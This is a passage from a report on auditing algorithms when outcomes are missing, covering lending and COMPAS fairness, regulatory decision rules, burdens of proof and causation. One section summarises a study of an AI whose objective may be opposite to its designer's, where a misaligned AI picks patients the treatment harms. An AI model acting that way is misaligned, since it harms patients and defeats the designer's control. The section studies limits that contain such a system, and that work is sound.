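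An alternative score can still be better for certain. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans. A score recommends approving 500 of the women and 700 of the men, but loan officers do not always follow it. Those it rejects include 200 women and 100 men with short credit histories, all of whom an alternative score would approve. An error is rejecting someone who would repay or approving someone who would default.

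| Applicants with short credit histories | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Received a loan and repaid | 110 | 55 |
| Received a loan and defaulted | 30 | 15 |
| Received no loan | 60 | 30 |
| Errors if the score rejects them all | 110 to 170 | 55 to 85 |
| Errors if the score approves them all | 30 to 90 | 15 to 45 |

The alternative cuts the gap in approval rates from 20 points to 10. Even in its worst case, where everyone without a loan would have defaulted, it makes 20 fewer errors among women and 10 fewer among men than the existing score, so it dominates that score whatever the missing outcomes are.

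The auditor has to compare the two scores under the same assumption about the missing outcomes. Both scores also reject 300 other women. If 250 of them received no loan, their unknown outcomes could add as many as 250 errors to each score's total. The ranges for the two totals would then overlap, but the alternative score would still make at least 20 fewer errors, because these women add the same number of errors to both totals.

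Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test for yes-or-no outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates, which the auditor knows exactly. The auditor makes the assumption most favourable to the company, that the existing algorithm's decision was right wherever an outcome is missing. If the algorithm is off the frontier under this assumption, it is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues prove that a single alternative, which does not use group membership as an input, then lowers both groups' error rates without widening the gap, again whatever the missing outcomes are. The calculation also gives the largest improvement that any algorithm could guarantee to both groups without widening the gap. In the lending example, this improvement is at least 1 percentage point, the gain that the alternative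 guarantees for men.

A lender could not escape this conclusion by speculating about the applicants it turned away. But the test requires many observed outcomes. Reversing a decision is certain to reduce errors only if the observed cases that favour reversal outnumber all other cases, including those with missing outcomes. If fewer than half of the applicants of each type received loans, no alternative can pass. The theorem also excludes types of applicant with no observed outcomes, so it does not cover a lender that applies a strict cut-off. If the test finds no alternative, the existing algorithm is on the frontier under at least one assumption about the missing outcomes, but that assumption may be false. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the test to data and are still working out how to allow for sampling error.

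They do provide a complete statistical test for auditors who assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption point identifies the frontier. A lender could contest it by arguing that its officers also relied on interviews or documents missing from the data, so the people they rejected were probably worse risks than they appear.

### How much riskier the rejected applicants would have to be

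An auditor can also ask how far the missing outcomes would have to differ from the observed ones before a conclusion fails. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, did this with 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which were funded. They built a credit score from the funded applications and assumed that applicants without loans were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans.

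Among funded applications, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for people with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. For all applications, the two groups' ranges of possible error do not overlap until Γ reaches 1.69. The bank could deny that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants only by arguing that some people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar people with loans.

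Another common measure, the probability that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, gives no such result. Among funded applications, this probability was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group. With Γ at only 1.25, the ranges are 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653, so the data do not show which group the score ranks more accurately.

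The assumption that people without loans were no safer than those with loans may also be wrong. As Rambachan and colleagues note, some applicants may have turned the bank down because a competitor had offered them credit, and those people may have been safer borrowers.

### Race, age and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received higher-risk scores. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

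Neither figure shows whether the same person would have received a different score as a member of another group. An algorithm is counterfactually fair if the score would have been the same. Nobody can observe one person in both groups, so the data usually only bound such counterfactual quantities. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that starts from a causal diagram showing which variables may affect others. The method samples many models that fit both the diagram and the data, and reports the range containing 95% of the results. The models include hidden causes, but a limited number of hidden states can represent every possibility. For example, 17 states are enough for four yes-or-no variables.

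The method divides the difference between groups into three parts. The direct effect is the attribute's own influence on the score, and the indirect effect works through later events such as convictions. The spurious effect comes from common causes, such as the neighbourhood where someone grew up. The table shows how many percentage points each part contributes to the difference in how often defendants scored above 5.

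| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 with under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men with women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The narrow interval for race contains little new information, although it looks like the strongest result. The direct and indirect effects are zero because the diagram has no path leading from race to the score. Rho and colleagues obtained the diagram by running a program that infers causal links from data and then applying their own judgement. With both effects at zero, the spurious effect has to equal the observed difference, and the interval only adds uncertainty to a number that the auditor could have calculated directly. The conclusion that none of the 25-point difference is a direct or indirect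 effect of race depends on the diagram, although the difference itself does not. A defendant's lawyer could challenge the diagram by arguing that biased policing gives Black people longer criminal records, which then raise their scores.

The results for age are fragile too. The table suggests that being over 30 directly lowers the score. But among people with the same charge and more than two prior offences, Rho and colleagues found that being over 30 instead of under 30 would raise the chance of a high score by 3 to 37 percentage points for a misdemeanour and 1 to 25 percentage points for a felony. For sex, both estimated effects could be positive or negative.

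These intervals are also narrower than worst-case bounds. They depend partly on the starting probabilities, as in Bou and colleagues' audit of a language model. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

### One disparity and two verdicts

An auditor who can measure a disparity directly must still decide how much is acceptable. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. They apply the test to Northpointe's claim, using data on 2,174 Black and white defendants with COMPAS scores of 5 or more. The disparity is the share of these Black defendants who reoffended minus the share of these white defendants who did.

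| Procedure | Lower bound at the 90% level | Verdict with a tolerance of 1 point | Verdict with a tolerance of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal certification | 2.51 points | Violation | No violation shown |
| Screening | 2.09 points | Alert | No alert |
| More sensitive screening | 2.35 points | Alert | No alert |

If the tolerance were 2 points, the verdict would depend on the statistical method. Formal certification would find a violation, but an earlier audit by Cherian and Candès, which used resampling, put the lower bound at 1.87 points.

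Screening is meant to give early warnings, and its alerts are weak evidence of a violation. Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups whose disparities all equalled the tolerance. With normally distributed data, the more sensitive screening wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of the audits, compared with 5% for certification.

A "violation" here means that high scores were more often wrong for white defendants. This supports Northpointe's narrow claim that high scores are no less reliable for Black defendants, and does not contradict ProPublica's figures. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot make high scores both equally reliable for the two groups and equally common among their non-reoffenders. The choice of measure can therefore determine which group appears disadvantaged, before anyone sets a tolerance.

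The limits in this audit are confidence bounds, which account only for sampling error. The audit takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it does not address selective labels.

Northpointe could also challenge the calculation. The theory requires the error in the white defendants' rate to be negligible, but Tang and colleagues estimated that rate from the same dataset. Allowing for this error would lower the bounds, perhaps to less than 1 point.

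Some disparities within smaller groups are much larger than either tolerance. Among people with high scores, white women under 25 reoffended at a rate at least 15.4 percentage points below the overall average, according to the certification procedure at the 90% level. But Tang and colleagues examined many combinations of race, sex and age without adjusting these bounds for the number of comparisons, so Northpointe could argue that some of the largest disparities arose by chance.

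## Choosing a regulatory action when only a range is known

An audit may leave a regulator with only a range of possible objectives for a system, and therefore a range of possible effects for any restriction on it. The regulator still has to decide, because waiting leaves the system as it is and more data of the same kind may never narrow the range of objectives to a single value.

Suppose the restriction would apply to the ranking platform with the unknown engagement weight. After counting the costs to the company and its users, the regulator concludes that the restriction's net benefit, compared with leaving the platform alone, is between −$2 million and $6 million. The net benefit is positive if the platform gives up a lot of user benefit for engagement, and negative if it gives up little.

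Manski treats the identified set as a list of possible states of the world and asks how to choose an action when any of them may be the true one. The approach assumes that the list is complete, so it offers no protection against a state nobody thought of.

### Four criteria applied to the restriction

One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. If the net benefit were between 1 and 6, restricting the platform would dominate leaving it alone. With a range of −2 to 6, neither action dominates, and the regulator needs another criterion.

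Under maximin, the regulator chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is −2 with the restriction and 0 without it, so the regulator does not restrict the platform. The choice would be the same if the range ran from −0.01 to 600. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) proved in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that a decision-maker can often satisfy maximin by keeping the status quo regardless of the data.

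Their theorem requires that the status quo's worst outcome be possible even when the new policy would not help. Suppose instead that the regulator treats the restriction's results as known to be zero and the unrestricted platform's effects as between −6 and 2. The difference between the two actions is unchanged, but the worst outcome of doing nothing is now −6, so maximin favours the restriction.

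Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences between actions. Here, an action's regret is how much worse it does than the best action in the true state, whereas in the pricing audits, regret compared an algorithm's past earnings with what it could have earned. Restricting the platform has a regret of at most 2, if the benefit is −2. Leaving it alone has a regret of up to 6. Under this rule, a regulator who must choose one or the other therefore restricts the platform. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for a wrong decision.

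With an all-or-nothing choice, this depends on whether the midpoint of the range is above zero. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar rule for deciding whom to treat. The rule compares the midpoint of the bounds on a person's chance of benefiting with a threshold that reflects the gains and losses.

The last criterion is expected welfare. The regulator assigns probabilities to the possible values, called a prior, and chooses the action with the higher average welfare. If every value from −2 to 6 is equally likely, the average is 2 and the regulator restricts. If only the two extremes are possible, the regulator restricts when the chance of 6 is above 25%.

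| Criterion | All-or-nothing choice | Restriction that can apply to some cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No answer | No answer |
| Maximin | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Minimax regret | Restrict | Restrict 75% of cases |
| Expected welfare, all values equally likely | Restrict | Restrict all cases |

### Where the 75% comes from

Suppose the regulator restricts a share a of cases, and benefits and harms are proportional to that share. If the true benefit is 6, the regulator should have restricted every case, so the regret is 6(1 − a). If the true benefit is −2, the regret is 2a. Values between these extremes give smaller regrets.

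| Share restricted | Regret if the benefit is 6 | Regret if the benefit is −2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Raising a reduces one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

6(1 − a) = 2a, so a = 6/8 = 0.75

For any range from L to U that includes zero, the share is U/(U − L). Manski defends such splits because a regulator who restricts every case or none may be wrong about all of them.

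The answer depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the lower end were −10, the share would fall to 37.5%, and a regulator with an all-or-nothing choice would not restrict the platform. A company therefore has a reason to argue that the restriction could have a very bad result, even if that is unlikely. Loose bounds can also change the decision, so an outer set that was tight enough to establish the sign of an effect may be too loose for this calculation. Opocher reports a related criticism, that the worst cases behind minimax results are often implausible.

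### Whether a regulator may restrict only some cases

The regulator could apply the restriction to a random 75% of users, or hold a lottery with a 75% chance of applying it to everyone. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, points out that the two are mathematically equivalent under minimax regret, but they differ for the people affected. The lottery puts everyone under the same rule, with a 25% chance that nobody is protected. Splitting the users gives each person the same chance of protection but leaves 25% of them unprotected.

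The equivalence also fails if large mistakes matter more than proportionally. If the regulator squares each regret before averaging, the best lottery restricts everyone with a probability of 90%, and its largest average squared regret is 3.6. Restricting 75% of users is better because it lowers that figure to 2.25. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that rules based on squared regret always treat a fraction of the population.

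Random assignment needs a legal justification, because a regulator normally has to explain why it treats similar parties differently. In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin argue that governments should test laws and regulations in randomised trials, and that agencies should eventually have to publish justifications for their decisions about randomisation. They expect politicians who disagree about a policy to accept a trial because each side expects the results to support its position. In a separate article, Abramowicz argues that US administrative law should give more deference to agencies that run such experiments than to those that adopt policies without this kind of evidence.

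These are proposals about what the law should allow, and they justify randomisation as a way to learn. That justification is weaker for a permanent 75% split, which the regulator adopts as a hedge. A temporary split with a date for reviewing the results would be easier to defend.

Fairness is a separate objection to splits. MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, stresses that random assignment also distributes benefits, since people in different groups live under different policies. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, considers a society that values equal treatment for its own sake. A regulator who shares that value can rule out splits and use the all-or-nothing answer, which raises the largest regret from 1.5 to 2. A split also knowingly restricts systems that may be harmless, whereas competitive firms almost always pass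 a safe test.

When algorithms interact, a split may not produce the average the formula assumes. If a regulator restricts three of four competing pricing algorithms, the fourth will respond to the new prices, and the result may be far from three quarters of the full effect. Splitting by separate markets would reduce this problem, but it would not help with a platform whose users all see one another's posts.

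### When the range is itself an estimate

So far the regulator has known the ends of the range exactly. Suppose instead that the range comes from a trial of the restriction in another country. The trial estimates a net benefit of 2, with standard error σ, and the regulator believes that the true effects at home and abroad differ by at most k = 4. The estimated range is again −2 to 6, but its centre is now uncertain.

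Jörg Stoye solved this problem in 2012, and *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) restates the solution with later additions. If k is at most √(π/2) × σ, or about 1.25σ, the only minimax-regret rule is to restrict the platform if the estimate is positive and leave it alone if the estimate is negative. The rule does not otherwise depend on k. With k = 4, it applies when the standard error σ is above about 3.2. Noise in the estimate already makes the decision vary from sample to sample, so deliberate randomisation adds nothing.

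A regulator who required statistical significance would make the opposite decision and leave the platform alone, because an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 3.5 is far from significant. Manski objects that conventional significance tests usually limit the probability of one kind of error to 5% while allowing 10–20% for the other, with no reason why a decision-maker should prefer that balance. The tests also don't account for how much harm each error would do.

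When k is larger than 1.25σ, infinitely many rules are optimal. The table shows what two of them recommend when the estimate is 2. The first, which Montiel Olea and colleagues identified, randomises or splits least often. The second, from Stoye's and Yata's work, changes more smoothly with the estimate.

| Standard error | Share restricted, least-splitting rule | Share restricted, smoother rule |
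|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 77% | 79% |
| 2.5 | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 97% |

The two rules can prescribe different actions even when the estimated range is entirely on one side of zero. If the estimate were 5 with a standard error of 1, the range would be 1 to 9. The least-splitting rule would restrict every case, while the smoother rule would restrict only 95% of them. Both have the same worst-case regret, so minimax regret gives no reason to prefer either. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the least-splitting rule because policymakers may be reluctant to treat people differently.

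Dominance does not help a regulator choose between decision rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that no rule dominates any other, even an eccentric one, when the data are normally distributed and the range can include both positive and negative values. A rule that restricts more often does better if the true benefit of restricting is positive and worse if it is negative, and the data cannot rule out either.

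Yata extended Stoye's solution to many estimates at once and to much more general assumptions about how the measured effects relate to the one of interest. He applied it to a programme that had built schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso. The data were informative about villages near the eligibility cut-off, and he asked whether to build schools in the top 20% of the villages that had missed it. For a plausible range of limits on how quickly the effect changes away from the cut-off, the decision under the rule is not to expand the programme, because the gain in enrolment would not justify the cost.

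Qiu and Stoye consider whether Colombia should raise the minimum test score for an educational subsidy. They estimate that doing so would lose about $6,350 for each affected student. They tried nine combinations of the size of the increase and the assumed limit on how the subsidy's effect varies. The rule keeps the current score in five of them and raises it with a probability of between 6% and 24% in the other four. They describe their limits as ad hoc and several other assumptions as leaps of faith.

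They also call two larger problems unsettled. Researchers have solved only a few decision problems exactly, often by guessing an answer and checking it, which will not work for complicated problems. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers an algorithm that provably comes close to the best mixture of rules from a given menu, but the algorithm needs a way to find the worst state for each mixture, which may itself be difficult.

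The other problem is how to approximate these decisions when the sample is large and the data are not exactly normal. If the range stays the same width while sampling error vanishes, too many decision rules perform equally well. In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) therefore let the width and the sampling error shrink together. They suggest that a regulator with so much data that sampling error hardly matters can put the estimated ends of the range into the formula U/(U − L).

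### Limiting an AI system whose objective could be hostile

A regulator or a company may also have to decide how much discretion to give an AI system when they have no useful record of its behaviour. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies an AI that either shares its designer's objective or pursues the exact opposite. The designer weighs the best case against the worst. In the platform example, a regulator who decided this way would restrict if the worst case had less than 75% of the weight.

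Suppose a treatment helps 4/9 of patients and harms the rest, with a payoff of 1 for each patient helped and −1 for each patient harmed. A hospital fixes how many patients to treat and lets an AI choose them. If the hospital treats 4/9 of patients and the AI has unlimited information, an aligned AI selects all the patients who benefit, for an average payoff of 4/9 across all patients. A misaligned AI selects only patients who are harmed, for an average of −4/9. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best, the weighted average is −1/9, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0.

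The hospital could instead restrict the AI's data so that no patient's predicted chance of benefit is below 1/3, and treat only 1/6 of patients. An aligned AI can still choose patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. With a misaligned AI, the payoff is at least −1/18, because at least 1/3 of the patients it chooses will benefit. The weighted total is now 1/36, so using the AI is worthwhile.

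Fudenberg and Liang proved that without limits on information, a cap on how many people the AI treats cannot improve the trade-off between best-case gain and worst-case loss. Each unit of gain comes with a unit of loss. They also found that a designer should rely on the AI first for groups in which the treatment helps close to half the people, where the designer's own default choice is least reliable.

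The result matters for regulators because they can easily check caps on use, but not limits on what an AI can infer from its data. To check such a limit, a hospital would need to know how informative a scan or clinical notes could be to a system more capable than its own analysts. The model also covers only a single decision. Fudenberg and Liang leave open what happens when the designer can watch the AI and learn about its objective. The bounds from an outcome-only audit would apply in that case.

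### The case for acting on one objective

Many scientists would choose the best-supported explanation of the platform's behaviour instead of starting from a range. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis and its predictions are the most likely to be true. The economist Milton Friedman accepted that choosing between theories that fit the evidence equally well is partly arbitrary, but thought simplicity and fruitfulness were sensible guides. Tom Sterkenburg uses statistical learning theory to argue that preferring simplicity is a good means to the learner's ends, without assuming that the truth is simple.

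People who favour maximum entropy instead choose the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with what they know, because any other would imply knowledge they don't have. If they know only that the restriction's benefit lies between −2 and 6, they treat every value in that range as equally likely, and the average of 2 favours restricting.

Bayesians object that minimax regret gives an extreme value the same influence whether its probability is one half or one in a million, and that it can make a decision depend on an option the regulator would reject. Suppose the regulator could also subsidise the platform, at a loss of 20 if the benefit of restriction is 6 and a gain of 5 if it is −2. The largest regret is now 7 for restricting, 6 for doing nothing and 26 for the subsidy. Adding the subsidy therefore makes the regulator switch from restricting to doing nothing, even though it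 rejects the subsidy itself. Maximising expected welfare never causes such a switch, and Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they were doing this.

Manski replies that nobody has given a serious reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, or even defined "simple" clearly in general, though he accepts that it may be well defined for algorithms of different computational complexity. A regulator can act without accepting any single hypothesis, and Manski's main complaint is that defenders of simplicity have not shown that choosing one leads to better decisions.

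In the platform example, the regulator's decision can depend on which value in the range the analyst picks. Suppose the restriction's benefit rises linearly with the engagement weight w, from −2 at w = 0.571 to 6 at w = 0.778, crossing zero at about 0.623. Both 3/5 and 2/3 are simple values that fit the platform's choices. An analyst who chose 3/5 would predict a benefit of −0.9 and leave the platform alone, while one who chose 2/3 would predict a benefit of 1.7 and restrict it.

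Maximum entropy has a milder version of the same difficulty, because its result depends on the scale used for the unknown weights. If every value of w is equally likely, the restriction has a 75% chance of doing good. If every ratio of the engagement weight to the benefit weight is equally likely, the chance is 85%. Both assumptions favour restriction here, but in a closer case the choice of scale could change the decision.

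Manski accepts a prior that the decision-maker finds credible. He is sceptical of what Savage's theorem adds, because its probabilities summarise hypothetical choices and need not reflect anyone's evidence. If the regulator has data on similar platforms, a prior based on those data is better than using only the ends of the range. Without such data, reporting the decision under several priors would at least show whether it depends on the prior. Manski also concedes that when no action dominates, a regulator using his approach can call a decision reasonable but cannot claim that it is the best one.

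### When to gather more evidence first

Evidence is worth at most what the regulator would gain from learning the restriction's exact benefit, and that gain depends heavily on the criterion the regulator uses to choose an action.

| Criterion | Most that exact knowledge is worth, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 |
| Expected welfare, all values equally likely | 0.25 |
| Minimax regret, restriction can be divided | 1.5 |
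| Minimax regret, all or nothing | 2 |

Under maximin, the evidence has no value because the worst outcome is zero with or without it. Under expected welfare, the regulator would restrict even without the evidence, so it helps only in the quarter of cases where the benefit is negative, avoiding an average loss of 1 in those cases. Under minimax regret, exact knowledge removes all remaining regret.

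Delay can also cause losses. Suppose the benefit builds up evenly over four years, the choice is all or nothing, and an investigation takes one year. If the platform stays unrestricted during that year, the regulator could lose up to 1.5, so the investigation is worth at most 0.5. If the regulator restricts the platform during the investigation, it could lose up to 0.5, so the investigation is worth at most 1.5. A temporary restriction is therefore better, provided the regulator can lift it and the company will not leave the market in the meantime.

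Evidence can be useful without revealing the exact benefit of restriction, because the regulator only needs to know whether the engagement weight w is above or below 0.623. If the platform always shows the item with the higher score, observing one more choice can almost settle the decision. Suppose one item leads another by 0.3 on engagement and trails it by 0.5 on user benefit, so the platform is indifferent between them at w = 0.625. If it shows the more engaging item, the benefit of restriction is between 0.08 and 6, and restricting dominates. If it shows the other item, the benefit is between −2 and 0.08, and leaving the platform alone risks a regret of only 0.08.

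A pair that splits the range for w in half, with a threshold of about 0.675, would be less useful, because the benefit could still be anywhere from −2 to 2 if the platform passed over the more engaging item. Instead of waiting for a pair with a threshold of 0.625 to appear, a regulator with the power to compel access could require the company to run its ranking system on one. The regulator would not have to see the code, but it would need to check that the company ran the system it actually uses.

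More data of the same kind may not help. In the foreign trial example, where k is 4, the largest expected regret before the results arrive is about 2.8 if the standard error is 10. It falls to 2 as the standard error falls to 3.2, then stays at 2 however large the trial becomes. Only a smaller k reduces it further. Halving k to 2, for instance by running a trial in a more similar country, would lower it to 1 if the standard error were below about 1.6.

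Opocher describes the general problem as jointly choosing, within a budget, what data to collect, how to analyse them and how to turn the results into a decision. Theoretical work usually fixes some of these in advance. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues study where to run an experiment when the results must guide policy elsewhere. They find that choosing a site uniformly at random is usually not close to optimal. When one site is the most similar to all the places where the policy would apply, their method selects it almost every time.

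A regulator can also learn while acting. When a planner deals with a series of groups over time, the results from earlier groups can guide the split for later ones, an approach Manski calls adaptive diversification. If the regulator restricts a randomly chosen 75% of separate markets, the other 25% provide a comparison. If the results narrowed the range for later markets to between 1 and 5, the regulator would restrict all of them. If the range became −2 to 1, the regulator would restrict a third of them.

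## Meeting a burden of proof with a range

A regulator choosing a policy can hedge between the two ends of a range, as minimax regret sometimes recommends, but a court usually cannot, because it has to decide whether the party with the burden of proof has established a particular fact. That party loses if the evidence leaves the question open.

### Above, below or across the threshold

Suppose a law limits how much weight a platform may give to engagement, and a regulator accuses the ranking platform of breaking it. The platform's two observed choices put its engagement weight w between 0.571 and 0.778.

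| Highest weight the law allows | Position of the range | If the regulator must prove a breach | If the company must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wholly above | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |
| 0.8 | Wholly below | Company wins | Company wins |
| 0.65 | Across | Company wins | Regulator wins |

If the limit is 0.5, every value in the range is a breach, so the regulator wins without knowing w exactly. If the limit is 0.8, every value complies. A limit of 0.65 falls inside the range, so a platform with a weight of 0.6 would comply and one with a weight of 0.75 would not, even though both would have made the same two choices. The evidence is then not enough to show whether the platform complied, and the side with the burden of proof loses.

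The burden of proof also affects what evidence the court will see. If the ranking system always picks the item with the higher score, running it on two items that score equally at w = 0.65 would settle the dispute. The company can run this test at any time, but it has little reason to if the regulator bears the burden and the range already crosses the limit. If the company bears the burden, it loses unless it produces the result.

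Sampling error and slack can move a case from one row of the table to another. The 95% confidence set calculated earlier, 0.515 to 0.821, still lies above 0.5 but includes 0.8. With a slack of 0.05, the regulator can no longer prove a breach of even the strictest limit. The company will therefore dispute the assumptions behind the range at least as hard as it disputes the data.

### Why a range is not a probability

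Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. About 62% of the range for w lies above the limit of 0.65, so a regulator might argue that a breach is 62% likely. That argument assumes every value in the range is equally probable, which nothing in the platform's choices supports. As with maximum entropy, the answer also depends on the scale. With a limit of 0.68, the probability of a breach is 47% if all values of w are equally probable and 63% if all ratios of the two weights are equally probable, so the expert's choice of scale would decide the verdict.

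The range supports a statement about probability when it lies wholly on one side of the limit. Suppose a court thinks there is a 70% chance that the assumptions behind the range all hold. If they hold, w is above 0.5, so the court must give at least a 70% probability to w being above 0.5. With a limit of 0.65, which falls inside the range, even a court that was certain of the assumptions could give a breach any probability from 0 to 1.

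The regulator needs three assumptions to be true at once: the score has only two ingredients, the slack is small, and the weight stayed the same between the two choices. If each has an independent 75% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 42%. Courts test the elements of a claim, such as negligence and causation, one at a time, and Ross notes in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that a claim can therefore succeed even if its elements are unlikely to all be true. That practice would not obviously help the regulator, because its three assumptions all support a single element.

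### Rules about purpose and rules about harm

The limit on engagement is a hypothetical rule. Existing legal rules more often concern an agreement, a disparity or an injury, and some don't require proof of the system's objective.

| Rule | What the accuser must prove | Role of a range for the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on engagement weight (invented) | The weight exceeds the limit | Can decide the case |
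| US ban on price-fixing | An agreement between competitors | Indirect evidence at most |
| US disparate-impact law | Disproportionate harm to a protected group | Not needed to show the harm |
| EU product liability | A defect, damage and a causal link | Not needed |

These methods are poorly suited to rules that depend on a person's intent, because the objective describes the system's choices, not what people at the company wanted or knew. Engineers who tried to promote user benefit but measured it badly might have built a platform that behaves as if w were 0.7. Internal emails would be better evidence of their intent than any number of ranking decisions.

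Some legal scholars would attribute intent to the software itself, and a few have argued that language models can have the criminal intent to collude. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, considers it a mistake to analyse pricing algorithms as if they were human conspirators. She wants regulators to look at how the systems are built, including how firmly they commit a company to a strategy, what data they use and whether many competitors get them from the same supplier. A regulator can check most of these features without estimating an objective, but it needs more access than an outcome-only audit provides.

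### Proving an agreement between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only to a contract, combination or conspiracy. High prices are not enough, because US courts treat tacit collusion, which involves no agreement, as lawful. According to Hartline and colleagues, the Supreme Court found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement in 1939 and 1946, but courts have since come to require one, partly because they can establish that an agreement exists.

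Courts may infer an agreement from parallel pricing combined with other evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Lawyers call this additional evidence "plus factors", and it typically includes some form of communication.

A bound can also exclude some possibilities without excluding enough to meet the burden of proof. Suppose an audit establishes that no plausible cost could make a seller's prices competitive. This rules out the explanation that the seller was competing with high costs, but it doesn't rule out tacit collusion, which also produces prices that no plausible cost would justify, and which US law counts as independent action. The regret audits and bidding tests described earlier could therefore help an authority decide whom to investigate, but a court would still need evidence of an agreement.

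Recent US cases on pricing software, which Chen reviews, have depended largely on how information moved between companies.

| Case | What mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage (rents), federal court | Landlords allegedly gave private data to a shared pricing service | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, 2023 |
| Yardi (rents), federal court | Similar allegations | Survived a motion to dismiss, 2024 |
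| MultiPlan (payments to doctors) | Alleged exchanges of sensitive information between people at the companies | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, 2025 |
| Cendyn (hotel rooms) | No allegation that hotels shared private data | Dismissed, and upheld on appeal in 2025 |
| Yardi (rents), California state court | Source code did not show that landlords shared confidential data | Yardi won before trial, 2025 |

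Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that the accusations were plausible enough to proceed. In the California case, the tenants had the source code but still could not show that confidential information had passed between landlords, so their theory failed. Rent records could not have settled that question, so an outcome-only audit would not have helped either side much.

An audit might matter more for a company that supplies one pricing algorithm to many sellers. Hartline and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Harrington for the view that current law already forbids such a supplier from coordinating sellers on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level. A failed audit could help show that the supplier knew the algorithm had this effect, but the accuser would still have to prove the coordination.

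EU competition law is slightly broader because it also covers "concerted practices", but it too lets firms take their competitors' foreseeable conduct into account. Some policymakers and scholars have proposed widening the definition of an agreement to cover algorithms that reach high prices without human contact.

### The probability that an exposure caused a harm

Under rules about harm, causation is often the difficult fact to prove. Suppose a user develops insomnia after a year of using a feed with autoplay, and sues the company. In most such cases, she must show that she probably would not have developed insomnia without autoplay. The probability of causation is the probability that she would not have developed it without autoplay, given that she used autoplay and became ill. Unlike the engagement weight, this is the probability of a claim, so a court can compare it directly with one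 half.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) show in *The Probability of Causation* why even excellent data usually give only a range for that probability. Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that 30% of users with autoplay develop insomnia, compared with 12% without it. The paper uses the same figures for headaches that clear up with and without aspirin. Let x be the share of users who would develop insomnia with autoplay but not without it. Given x, the two rates determine the size of every other group.

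| Type of user | Share of all users |
|---|---|
| Insomnia only with autoplay | x |
| Insomnia either way | 0.30 − x |
| Insomnia only without autoplay | x − 0.18 |
| No insomnia either way | 0.88 − x |

No share can be negative, so x lies between 0.18 and 0.30. Among the 30% who develop insomnia with autoplay, the fraction who would have avoided it without autoplay is x/0.30, which is between 0.6 and 1. The trial cannot narrow this range further, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without autoplay.

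In general, the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if that is negative. RR is the relative risk, the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The upper bound is the share of unexposed people who are not harmed divided by the share of exposed people who are, capped at 1.

| Harm rate if exposed | Harm rate if not exposed | Probability of causation | More likely than not? |
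|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 0.60 to 1 | Yes |
| 30% | 20% | 0.33 to 1 | Not settled |
| 90% | 60% | 0.33 to 0.44 | No |

A relative risk above 2 puts the whole range above one half, but a relative risk below 2 can still leave the upper bound above one half, as the second row shows. The upper bound can fall below one half only if more than half of unexposed people suffer the harm. For rarer harms, a company cannot disprove causation with these two rates alone.

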